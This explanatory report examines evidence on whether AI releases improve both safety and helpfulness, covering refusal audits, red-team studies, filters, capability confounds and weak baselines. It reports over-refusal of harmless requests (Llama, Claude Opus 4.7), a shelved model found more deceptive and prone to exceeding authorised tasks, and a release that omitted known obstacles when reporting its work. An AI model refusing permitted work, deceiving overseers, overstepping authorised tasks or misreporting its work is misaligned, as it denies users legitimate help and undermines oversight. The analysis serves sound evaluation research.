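OpenAI went further on jailbreaks, writing in the system card that it believed the high refusal rates reflected "the effectiveness of our robustness training". To test that claim, OpenAI would need a matched version of GPT-6 Astra without the new robustness work.

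Companies tend to describe a new method and a better score in the same paragraph, so readers can easily confuse the claim that a new model scores better with the claim that the method caused the improvement. When Meta announced Llama 3 in April 2024, for example, it said that improvements in post-training had substantially reduced false refusals, although Llama 3 also had new pretraining.

### Repeating the test on Llama models

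Independent researchers can check such claims by giving successive models the same prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* tested 21 open-weight models this way, including three generations of Llama. On harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, over-refusal rose from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%.

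Some of the refusals were quite unreasonable. Llama-3-8B declined to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

These results don't refute Meta's claim, because ToxiGen covers only one kind of request. On XSTest, the same audit found that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of prompts, while Zhang and colleagues had found that Llama-2-70B-Chat refused 26.8% of the safe prompts. The figures come from different tests of models of different sizes, but they suggest Llama 3 may have become less cautious about alarming words such as "kill" while remaining cautious about demographic groups. Whether a new release refuses less can depend on which harmless requests researchers choose.

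The audit also shows why near-perfect safety scores reveal little about progress. Harmful compliance on ToxiGen was already below 0.12%, so later Llama models could hardly become safer on it, and only over-refusal could change much. A harder set of harmful prompts might have shown a safety gain to weigh against the extra refusals.

The researchers ran the models on their own computers, so no company filter could affect the answers, and the differences come from the models and the format of the prompts. But Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ in size, pretraining and post-training, and the audit can't separate their effects.

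The audit found that models within a family behaved more alike than models from different families, and took this as a sign that post-training matters more than architecture. That seems plausible, but successive models from one company often share pretraining data and methods too. The differences between families were also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

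Across all 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost unrelated (*r* = −0.032). On OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B did worse on both, at 11.12% and 0.30%. Replacing Llama with Qwen would therefore lower both rates, even though neither company had changed its safety method.

### Claude Opus on biology prompts

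Another repeat test found that a newer model had become more cautious without becoming better at recognising risk. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that described the same task but named different target proteins. One set asked for a protein that would bind tightly to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein, or a bacterial toxin that US authorities list as a dangerous agent.

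Each model answered every request five times under the same short system prompt, the standing instruction given to a model before the user's message. Models from other companies then classified the answers. This design allows harmless and risky targets to be compared on the same task.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more of the 141 prompts, and no prompt changed in the other direction. If each of those changes had been equally likely to go either way, the probability that all 23 would be new refusals is:

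(1/2)²³ ≈ 1 in 8 million

So the increase was very unlikely to be due to chance. To find out whether the model had also become better at recognising risk, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model gets a *J* of 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Opus 4.7 had a 65% lower *J* than the earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests. Grok 4.20 had the best *J*, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by total refusals.

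This measure counts refusing a dual-use request as correct, which is debatable for some of these tasks. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the starting point for a treatment. The drop in *J* still counts against Opus 4.7 on this test, because refusing more harmless requests would be undesirable under almost any policy.

Weidener and colleagues concluded that refusals from Anthropic's models probably came from the company's wider software system, which could include filters, and not from the models' weights. They placed 99.8% of these models' clear refusals in the same category, safety policy, and thought the uniform wording looked more like a small set of templates than case-by-case reasoning. They also tried four other system prompts on 36 of the requests. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from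 other companies varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

This evidence is suggestive, but a model can also learn to refuse uniformly. Anthropic could settle the question by running Opus 4.6 and 4.7 with no filters, and then both behind the same filter. If the difference disappeared without the filters, the change in refusals would be no evidence of how Anthropic had trained the newer model.

### Four companies, two generations

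In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested two generations of models from each of four companies. Professional red-teamers, who try to make models misbehave, wrote 726 harmful prompts, half of them with images. Human raters scored the harmfulness of each answer on a five-point scale. The table compares each company's newer model with its older one.

| Older and newer model | Refusals | Successful attacks |
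|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Substantially fewer | More |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | Substantially fewer | More |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | Slightly fewer | Fewer |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | More | About the same |

Only Mistral's Pixtral models improved in both columns, and they were the least safe in each generation. Pixtral Large still produced harmful content for at least half of the prompts. A weak baseline may again have left plenty of room for improvement.

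The reported sizes of the changes are less reliable than most of their directions. Ford and colleagues state that successful attacks on the GPT models rose by 8%, but their figures for the two generations imply a rise of about 21 percentage points. They also report a 5% fall for Qwen, but the separate figures show almost no change.

Another concern is that 17 people rated the first generation and 12 rated the second, and a stricter second panel would make the newer models look more harmful. That can't explain all the results, because a stricter panel would have made the Pixtral models look worse too.

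All of the prompts were adversarial, so fewer refusals on them don't necessarily mean a model serves ordinary users better. More successful attacks also don't necessarily mean more severe harm, because Ford and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained any harmful content. GPT-5's safe-completion training encourages partial answers where an older model might have refused, and some raters may have considered those answers mildly harmful.

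This may help explain why OpenAI's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 Thinking had the opposite result. The choice of predecessor could also matter, since Ford and colleagues compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They don't claim to know what caused any of the changes. They used the companies' public interfaces, so they couldn't see the training or any filters.

### Models that are never released

System cards usually cover models that a company has decided to release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

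Selection of this kind can make joint gains look more common than they are. As shown earlier, a change with no real effect has a 1/4 chance of appearing to improve both safety and helpfulness if errors in the two scores are independent. Suppose that a company releases a new model only if its safety score has risen. The chance that a released model shows a joint gain is then:

(1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2

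If the company also rejects every model whose helpfulness score has fallen, all of its releases will improve on both safety and helpfulness. Someone who saw only the releases might conclude that the company's training methods reliably improve both, even though three-quarters of the models it trained did not show both gains.

Release decisions also reflect real differences between models. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as deceptive as its tests indicated, OpenAI's customers were better off without it. In that case, testing the model and deciding not to release it helped make OpenAI's products safer. But researchers judging OpenAI's training methods need to count GPT-6.1 Astra as well as the released models.

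The decision also changed the baseline for the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and used it as the baseline, the same model might have looked like a clear improvement.

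Companies sometimes release models with mixed results and report the losses. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests and had minor regressions, such as greater susceptibility to harmful system prompts. Selection is therefore unlikely to be strict on every measure, and it probably has the most effect on the tests that a model must pass before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes new alignment tests that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it, so some models may be dropped even earlier.

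### Changes in filters and refusal settings

Companies can also change how much a product refuses without training a new base model. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested one version of the model with different safeguards for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early variant with the external biology filters turned off rarely refused requests for help evading screening. With all the production safeguards on, the model refused them every time.

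SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. The new variant refused every request in that test even without the external filters. Because this work changed the safeguards while keeping the underlying model fixed, it shows that the filters were responsible for most of the early refusals. Testing only the finished product could not have shown this.

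Stricter refusal boundaries can make a model safer but also make it refuse more harmless requests. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, Sol, after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI would have to measure over-refusal before and after the adjustment to show that it did more than trade helpfulness for safety.

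The same model can refuse different requests from different users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A single over-refusal rate can't describe both groups, and a biologist flagged by mistake may find the new product less helpful than the old one.

Filters create a further problem when they pass a request to another model. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers some requests to Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis included these fallback answers in its scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

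On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the change only in a separate log. Testers who missed the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators also compared models on tasks that Fable 5 completed without a switch. This comparison isolates Fable 5's own work, but it leaves out the science questions that its filters were most likely to flag, so it can't measure how helpful the product is to a scientist.

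### The case for comparing whole products

Companies can defend these comparisons by arguing that customers care about the total effect of an upgrade, including any changes to policy and filters.

Needless refusals can be especially disruptive in automated work. Weidener and colleagues point out that when an AI model coordinates several tools to design a protein, one refusal can stop the whole process. They cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task. Whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter makes little difference to a laboratory choosing a model.

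This defence applies only if the company tests the product customers will use. OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Astra safety tests without external filters to check that the model's own behaviour met the company's standards. That is a sensible safety check, but customers may encounter more refusals than the tests suggest. Running the same harmful and harmless prompts again with the production filters on would give customers the comparison they need, and would cost much less than training a second model.

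## How far general capability predicts safety scores across models

Researchers can compare many models to see whether more capable ones usually get higher safety scores. If so, a new release may look safer simply because it is more capable.

### The *Safetywashing* study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this relationship across 26 chat models. They first collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, and put the benchmarks on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most:

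capability score = *w*₁ × score₁ + *w*₂ × score₂ + … + *w*₁₂ × score₁₂

This single capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. The score was 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, −1.86 for Llama-2-7B and −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5-0.5B.

Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This statistic, written *ρ*, compares two rankings. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers called a correlation below 0.40 low. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675.

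In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a better or safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Human preference (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Coping with misleading or altered text (ANLI, AdvGLUE) | 0.82, 0.66 |
| Avoiding bias (Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, ambiguous BBQ questions) | 0.33, 0.29, −0.37 |
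| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied rose strongly with general capability. Tests of what a model knows tended to show this pattern, while tests of how it behaves often didn't. The researchers warned against relying on that distinction without measuring how each benchmark's scores vary with capability.

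The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the values are out of date, but they show that the choice of safety test matters for claims that a method improves both safety and helpfulness. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues classed as alignment benchmarks, are also common measures of helpfulness. A stronger base model alone might explain why a release improved on both MT-Bench and TruthfulQA. Capability is a much less likely explanation for gains on both MT-Bench and jailbreak resistance, because stronger models in this group tended to resist jailbreaks slightly less well.

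A test's scoring method can matter as much as its subject. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, correlated at 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU, while a different measure of calibration error correlated at only 0.20. Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, it can be misleading for comparing different models, even if it is fair for comparing two calibration methods on one model.

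### Results from newer models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to each other. The main findings held when the researchers separately analysed models released before and after October 2024.

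Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning alone can raise the score.

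Scores on OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, were much more closely related to scores on other over-refusal tests than to scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. So greater capability is a less obvious explanation for a drop in needless refusals than for a better BBQ score.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that how well capability predicts safety scores can depend on the metric, even within one benchmark. R-Judge asks a model whether a recorded series of agent actions was unsafe. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones correlated with MMLU at 0.71. Accuracy on the safe records alone correlated with MMLU at 0.16. This second correlation was 0.85 among the first nine models tested and fell as the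 researchers added more.

The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across a group of 41. The difference could be due to chance. Capability may help models resist jailbreaks more than it did in 2024, but even 0.34 is low by Ren and colleagues' standard.

Larger models can also be less safe than smaller ones from the same family. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, generated new adversarial prompts and found that safety fell from 93.8% for Gemma 3 1B to 85.5% for Gemma 3 27B. An older, fixed set of tests showed a gap of only 1.1 points, because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum.

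### What a correlation can't show about one release

A high correlation between capability and safety scores makes it plausible that a better base model explains a gain in both safety and helpfulness, but it doesn't prove this for any particular release. Companies with stronger models may also have more money, staff and data for safety training. Safety scores would then rise with capability across the industry even if capability had no effect on safety.

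Wang and colleagues found signs that safety scores depend on the developer. Within individual companies, the average correlation between capability and safety was near zero (0.26 for jailbreak resistance and −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios). Models from different developers often had quite different safety scores even when their capability scores were similar. The averages are uncertain because the researchers had only a few models from each company, but they don't fit a simple rule that more capable models are safer.

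A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much safety scores change with capability, so readers need the slope as well. If every step up in capability added a tenth of a point to a safety score, the correlation would be perfect, but capability couldn't explain a ten-point gain between two similar models.

Ren and colleagues considered a norm of holding the model constant when testing safety methods, as the matched experiments described earlier do. They thought such norms had been too weak because researchers easily ignore them in later work. They preferred safety benchmarks whose scores don't rise with capability, and asked the creators of new benchmarks to report the correlation between safety scores and capability.

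### Seventy-two models controlling a robot

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models and found almost no tendency for those that refused more harmful requests to also refuse more harmless ones. We would expect that tendency if safety and helpfulness always conflicted.

Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room. It received a description of the room, a list of 11 robot skills and one instruction, and planned the robot's actions. The researchers used 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one as a harmless instruction of similar length and structure, and later judged the models' responses.

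On average, the models violated medical ethics on 54.4% of the harmful instructions and refused 11.9% of the harmless ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.099 (*p* = 0.408), not significantly different from zero. If the models are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.32 to 0.14, so a strong trade-off across the whole group is unlikely. The earlier audit of 21 open-weight models had a similar result.

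Other tests gave different results. *OR-Bench* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.89 between the rates at which models refused toxic and safe prompts, and Deniz and colleagues also found that safety and over-refusal were strongly linked across 24 models. The choice of harmless prompts may explain much of the difference. OR-Bench uses safe prompts that look harmful, and SSP-Bench uses safe questions with worrying wording. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction to serve the patient's welfare, which probably made it easier to accept. In their test, 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions, so there was little variation from which to detect a correlation.

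### How pooling can hide a trade-off

Nakao and Takemoto found a different pattern within two model families, where the versions that committed fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions. The correlation between violations and over-refusal was −0.893 (*p* = 0.007) among seven Claude models and −0.821 (*p* = 0.023) among seven Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions.

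A trade-off inside each family can disappear when researchers combine the families. Suppose that two developers each release three models, with these invented results:

| Model | Violations | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, cautious | 10% | 11% |
| Developer A, middle | 20% | 7% |
| Developer A, permissive | 30% | 3% |
| Developer B, cautious | 60% | 13% |
| Developer B, middle | 70% | 9% |
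| Developer B, permissive | 80% | 5% |

Within each company, every 10-point fall in violations comes with a 4-point rise in over-refusal, so the correlation is −1. Across all six models, the linear correlation is −0.02. Developer A's models are much safer and also refuse slightly less than Developer B's, and this difference between companies cancels out the within-company trade-off when the models are combined.

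The real differences between families were just as large. The Claude models averaged a violation rate of 13.5%, and the Llama models 80.7%. The pattern among a company's own models is more relevant to deciding how cautious to make its next one than a comparison with another company's models. But, like any comparison of successive releases, that pattern can't isolate the effect of a safety method.

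The evidence for these trade-offs is suggestive at best. Nakao and Takemoto looked within the two families after noticing high over-refusal in some of their models, and seven models is a very small sample. Correcting for a search through all seven family groups they compared elsewhere in the study would raise the two *p*-values to about 0.05 and 0.16. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between two agent-safety measures was −0.64 among seven models but 0.02 among 18. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A correlation as strong as the one among Claude models would occur by chance much less often.

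Nakao and Takemoto also tried adding a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, with no significant overall change in over-refusal. But the average hid a large increase in over-refusal by MedGemma-4B, a medical model, which refused 7.0% of harmless instructions without the reminder and 96.3% with it.

### Adjusting for capability

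Regression offers a way to estimate how much of a gain capability would predict. Researchers fit a line through the scores of many models, then check whether a new model lies above or below it. Suppose that existing models follow these invented lines:

expected safety = 40 + 0.5 × capability

expected helpfulness = 20 + 0.9 × capability

A company's old model has a capability score of 60 and lies on both lines, with 70 for safety and 74 for helpfulness. Its new model has a capability score of 80, and scores 82 for safety and 91 for helpfulness. The company can report gains of 12 and 17 points. But the increase in capability predicts much of this:

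safety: 12 − (0.5 × 20) = 2 points above expectation

helpfulness: 17 − (0.9 × 20) = 1 point below expectation

After the adjustment, the joint gain has become a small trade-off.

The adjustment can easily remove too much. Suppose capability adds only 0.2 points of safety per point, and the other 0.3 comes from the extra safety training that developers of stronger models tend to do. Capability would then explain only 4 of the 12 points, leaving 8 for safety training and other changes. The regression line would be the same if capability accounted for the full 0.5, so we can't tell from the regression which case is true.

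Adjusting for capability can also remove too little of its effect. Scores on a few benchmarks are an imperfect measure of capability, and random errors in that measure usually make the fitted line too flat. Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA, which mainly test knowledge and scientific reasoning, and noted that these tests leave out planning and tool use. An agent might be safer because it plans better, and the adjustment would miss this.

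Safety training can also change the capability score. If a method makes a model worse at mathematics, adjusting for the lower score treats that loss as a difference between base models and makes the method look better than it is. Adjusting for the base model's capability score instead would avoid this, but many companies don't publish one.

A frontier release is often more capable than the older models used to fit the line between capability and safety scores, and the relationship may change beyond their range. Safety scores also have a maximum, so a straight line can predict more than 100%. If models typically land six points above or below the line, a difference of one or two points means very little.

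Nakao and Takemoto used a regression of this kind on 45 open-weight models, with size and release date in place of a capability score. An increase of one standard deviation in log size was associated with 10.5 percentage points fewer violations, and a release date one standard deviation later with 13.0 points fewer. Model family explained almost no additional variation, which seems to conflict with the large differences between developers that Wang and colleagues found. But the regression covered only four families and left out all the proprietary models. The association with release date could reflect better safety training, better base models or both.

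### Newer models that have practised the task

Capability scores can mislead because newer models have often trained on the kind of task a benchmark uses. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer examples to pretraining without including any of the test's questions.

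They compared 56 base models trained before or after November 2023, using a regression that controlled for pretraining compute:

accuracy = chance level + effect of compute + *θ* × newer

Here "newer" is 1 for a model trained after the cutoff and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at the same compute. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

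To check this explanation, they gave the task training only to a set of older models. These models then led the versions without it by about 9 and 22 points, much like the original gap between new and old models. Training both groups further removed the leads. The findings also held for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, so an old assistant can be a weak baseline simply because it has had less practice with the test's format.

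Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found the same problem in comparisons of base models with versions fine-tuned for reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to familiarise every model with the test, first on one labelled example and then on the test questions without their answers, treating the model's most common answer to each question as correct. Before this training, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, the gap nearly disappeared. The exceptions included DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model and kept a consistent lead.

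Training a model on a task can help users who need that task. But a higher score from that training doesn't show that the model is more capable in general, let alone that a safety method made it more helpful. A safety score could rise in the same way if a developer trained its new model on prompts resembling a public safety test.

Equal practice is harder to arrange for safety tests, because training every model to refuse harmful requests could erase the difference under study. The extra training has to teach the format without teaching the safety behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an example with a model pretrained on data from which dangerous biology had been filtered out. The model did worse than an unfiltered one on WMDP's biology questions, as intended, but the filter might also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained both models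 on 98,764 multiple-choice examples from MMLU's training set. The filtered model still did significantly worse on the dangerous biology questions, so unfamiliarity with the format was not the main reason for its low score.

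## Re-tests of published gains against stronger baselines

The most direct way to check a reported gain is to repeat the comparison with a stronger baseline. Few researchers have done this for safety methods, so most of the evidence comes from training for instruction following and mathematical reasoning. Many gains in those areas shrank or disappeared when re-tested, though some held up.

### AI feedback and the answers it competed with

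The re-test closest to safety training concerns AI feedback, the technique behind Constitutional AI. Developers of open models often used it to teach instruction following. They first trained a model on example answers, many written by GPT-3.5, then had the stronger GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers and trained the model to favour GPT-4's choices. The second step improved the models considerably, but only that step used GPT-4, so the gain might have come from the stronger teacher rather than from the use of feedback.

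Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this by having GPT-4 write the example answers too. They used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public set of chatbot conversations, and base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

| Training | Example answers | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual SFT | GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | The usual baseline |
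| Usual AI feedback | GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Better than usual SFT, often by over 10 points |
| Stronger SFT | GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as usual AI feedback or better, on every base model |
| Stronger SFT and AI feedback | GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Little or no better than stronger SFT |

The points are win rates against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The pattern was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 as teacher and judge.

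The base model also had a large effect. After the usual AI feedback, Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons and Mistral 7B won 71.1%. When Sharma and colleagues swapped the two models' feedback data, Llama won 47.6% and Mistral won 68.5%. Mistral therefore led Llama by 23.5 points on either set of feedback data.

Part of the design favoured AI feedback, because the same model supplied the training preferences and judged the final test. But the tuning favoured SFT, because the researchers tried three learning rates for it and only one for the feedback step. Trying more rates for the feedback step might have restored some of AI feedback's advantage.

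The likely explanation is that feedback can only favour answers in the training pairs. If GPT-3.5 wrote one answer and a small model wrote the other, GPT-4 could probably have written a better one than either.

This experiment measured instruction following, not harmlessness, and Sharma and colleagues note that AI feedback might still be a cheap way to teach safe behaviour. Their criticism doesn't directly apply to Constitutional AI, whose supervised stage used the assistant's own revised answers rather than a weaker outside model's. To test harmlessness the same way, researchers could have the judge write safe answers, train one copy of a model on them, and compare it with a copy trained on the judge's preferences.

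AI feedback also improved on SFT even when the labelling model was the same size as the model being trained, according to Google DeepMind slides on the study by Lee and colleagues. The gain therefore can't come from using a larger judge, but it could still reflect weak example answers in the SFT data.

### Starting scores that were too low

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu took the starting-model scores reported in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and compared them with official or standardised scores for the same models. Several of the papers had reported large gains from random rewards, or from no outside reward at all. In most of the seven, the reported starting score was so low that the true improvement was unclear. In quite a few, the trained model did worse than the starting model does when tested properly.

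The table gives three results on MATH500, rounded to whole percentages. The first two come from *Spurious Rewards* and the third from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. The standardised scores come from the re-tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Model and training | Reported start | Reported result | Standardised start | Gain over standardised start |
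|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards | 49 | 70 | 64 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards | 49 | 78 | 64 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one training example | 36 | 74 | 52 | 22 |

All three gains shrink but remain positive. The last column mixes two ways of testing, though, and a better set-up might also raise the trained model's score, which would make the true gain larger than the column suggests. The comparison therefore shows that the published gains are unreliable but doesn't establish their true size. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and the models' individual answers so that others could test the base and trained models in the same way.

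The low baseline scores probably came from ordinary testing choices, such as an unsuitable temperature, a tight limit on answer length, or grading software that missed correct answers in an unexpected format. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to cope with those choices, a developer could get the same benefit by changing the prompt and settings.

### Repeating the tests on one standard set-up

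To avoid comparing scores from different set-ups, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the tests themselves on both the starting models and the trained models, using the same software and hardware and tuning the settings for each model. Consistent testing matters on small tests such as the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points.

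One study re-tested nine models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same 1.5B reasoning model. Only DeepScaleR showed robust, significant improvements across the tests. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 28.7% and 22.3% for the starting model. OpenRS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but its three versions scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, which was not significantly better than the starting model.

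One success in nine makes the field look slightly worse than it was. Two of the models came from a project that aimed for shorter answers rather than more accurate ones. Two others made modest gains that did not carry over significantly to the 2025 questions.

Whether a method appeared to improve a model also depended on the choice of baseline. Three reinforcement learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, but the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions scored 82.9%. Another model, Open Reasoner Zero, beat the instruction-tuned version of its own base model on five of six tests.

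Gains from supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning held up well. Training an instruction-tuned Qwen model this way to produce OpenThinker raised its MATH500 score from 77.1% to 88.3% and its 2025 AIME score from 7.3% to 26.0%.

### Gains that appear on only some base models

A gain that replicates on one base model can disappear on another. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with correct and random rewards. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and on Operation, a set of reasoning puzzles.

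| Reward | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, Operation | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.8 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 60.4 |
| Random | 57.5 | 26.8 | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 38.6 | 82.4 | 76.0 |

On MATH500, random rewards improved Qwen but made Llama worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes such results to contamination, meaning that Qwen saw test questions during pretraining. Wu and colleagues found signs of this on MATH500 but not on Operation, where random rewards helped both models. They propose that random rewards work when a model can already solve many of the problems if it gets several attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

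1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Even a poor reward might then be enough to bring out an ability the model already has.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards improved both models on all 11 tests. The size of Qwen's gain is less certain, because its starting score on MATH500 was 40.8%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same model. Compared with that higher score, correct rewards added about 6 points instead of 30, and random rewards made the model worse.

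Safety methods can depend on the base model too, as the tests of critique and revision on four open models showed.

### Software faults that weakened the baseline

A bug can also weaken a baseline. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) re-tested methods that combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning in one stage. Earlier papers had reported that these methods beat the standard approach of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

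The most serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software often splits a batch of examples into smaller parts, works out how each part should change the model, and adds the results before updating it. With one memory-saving setting, DeepSpeed silently used only the first part.

A smaller bug in another library, OpenRLHF, gave short answers too much weight by averaging the averages of different groups without accounting for how many tokens each group had. If one group has 100 tokens with an average error of 1 and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 2, the correct average is 1.9, but the faulty calculation gives 1.5.

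Fixing both bugs raised the SFT baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3 to 54.0 on six tests. The newer methods ran on different software without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug had weakened only the baseline. Limozin and colleagues also ran the full standard approach on six mathematics tests. It averaged 57.0, compared with 53.2 for the best published result among five newer methods. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was much larger, 43.7 against 21.5.

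Poor tuning also weakened the SFT baseline for SRFT, the strongest of the newer methods on Qwen. The baseline's learning rate was ten times lower than the rate other teams used. Better settings reduced SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1. SRFT kept an advantage on three tests outside mathematics, averaging 62.5 against 59.9 for the standard approach. Limozin and colleagues also point out that one of the newer methods might still bring gains if it started from a properly trained SFT model.

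These bugs could affect safety research, because the faulty code was in general tools for SFT. The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024, so it can't have affected the original Constitutional AI or Safe RLHF experiments. Later safety papers that used the same setting may have understated their SFT baselines. Two models with the same base, data and learning rate can still differ because of these bugs if researchers train them with different software. Retraining the baseline in a second library would be a useful check.

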